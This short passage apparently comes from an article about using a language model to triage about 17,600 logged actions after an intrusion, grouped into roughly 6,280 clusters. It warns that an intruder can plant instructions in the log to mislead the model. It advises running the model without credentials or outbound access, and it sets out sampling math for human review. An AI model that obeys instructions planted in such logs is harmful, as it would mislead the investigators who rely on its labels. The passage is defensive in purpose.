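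An intruder can write instructions into the log to mislead the model that reads it. The model should therefore run without credentials or outbound access, and people should check its work. Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups. If someone checked 100 random groups that the model had labelled harmless and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 3%. That could still leave almost 190 groups mislabelled, so a person should read everything that involves a signing key, a production database or the build pipeline.
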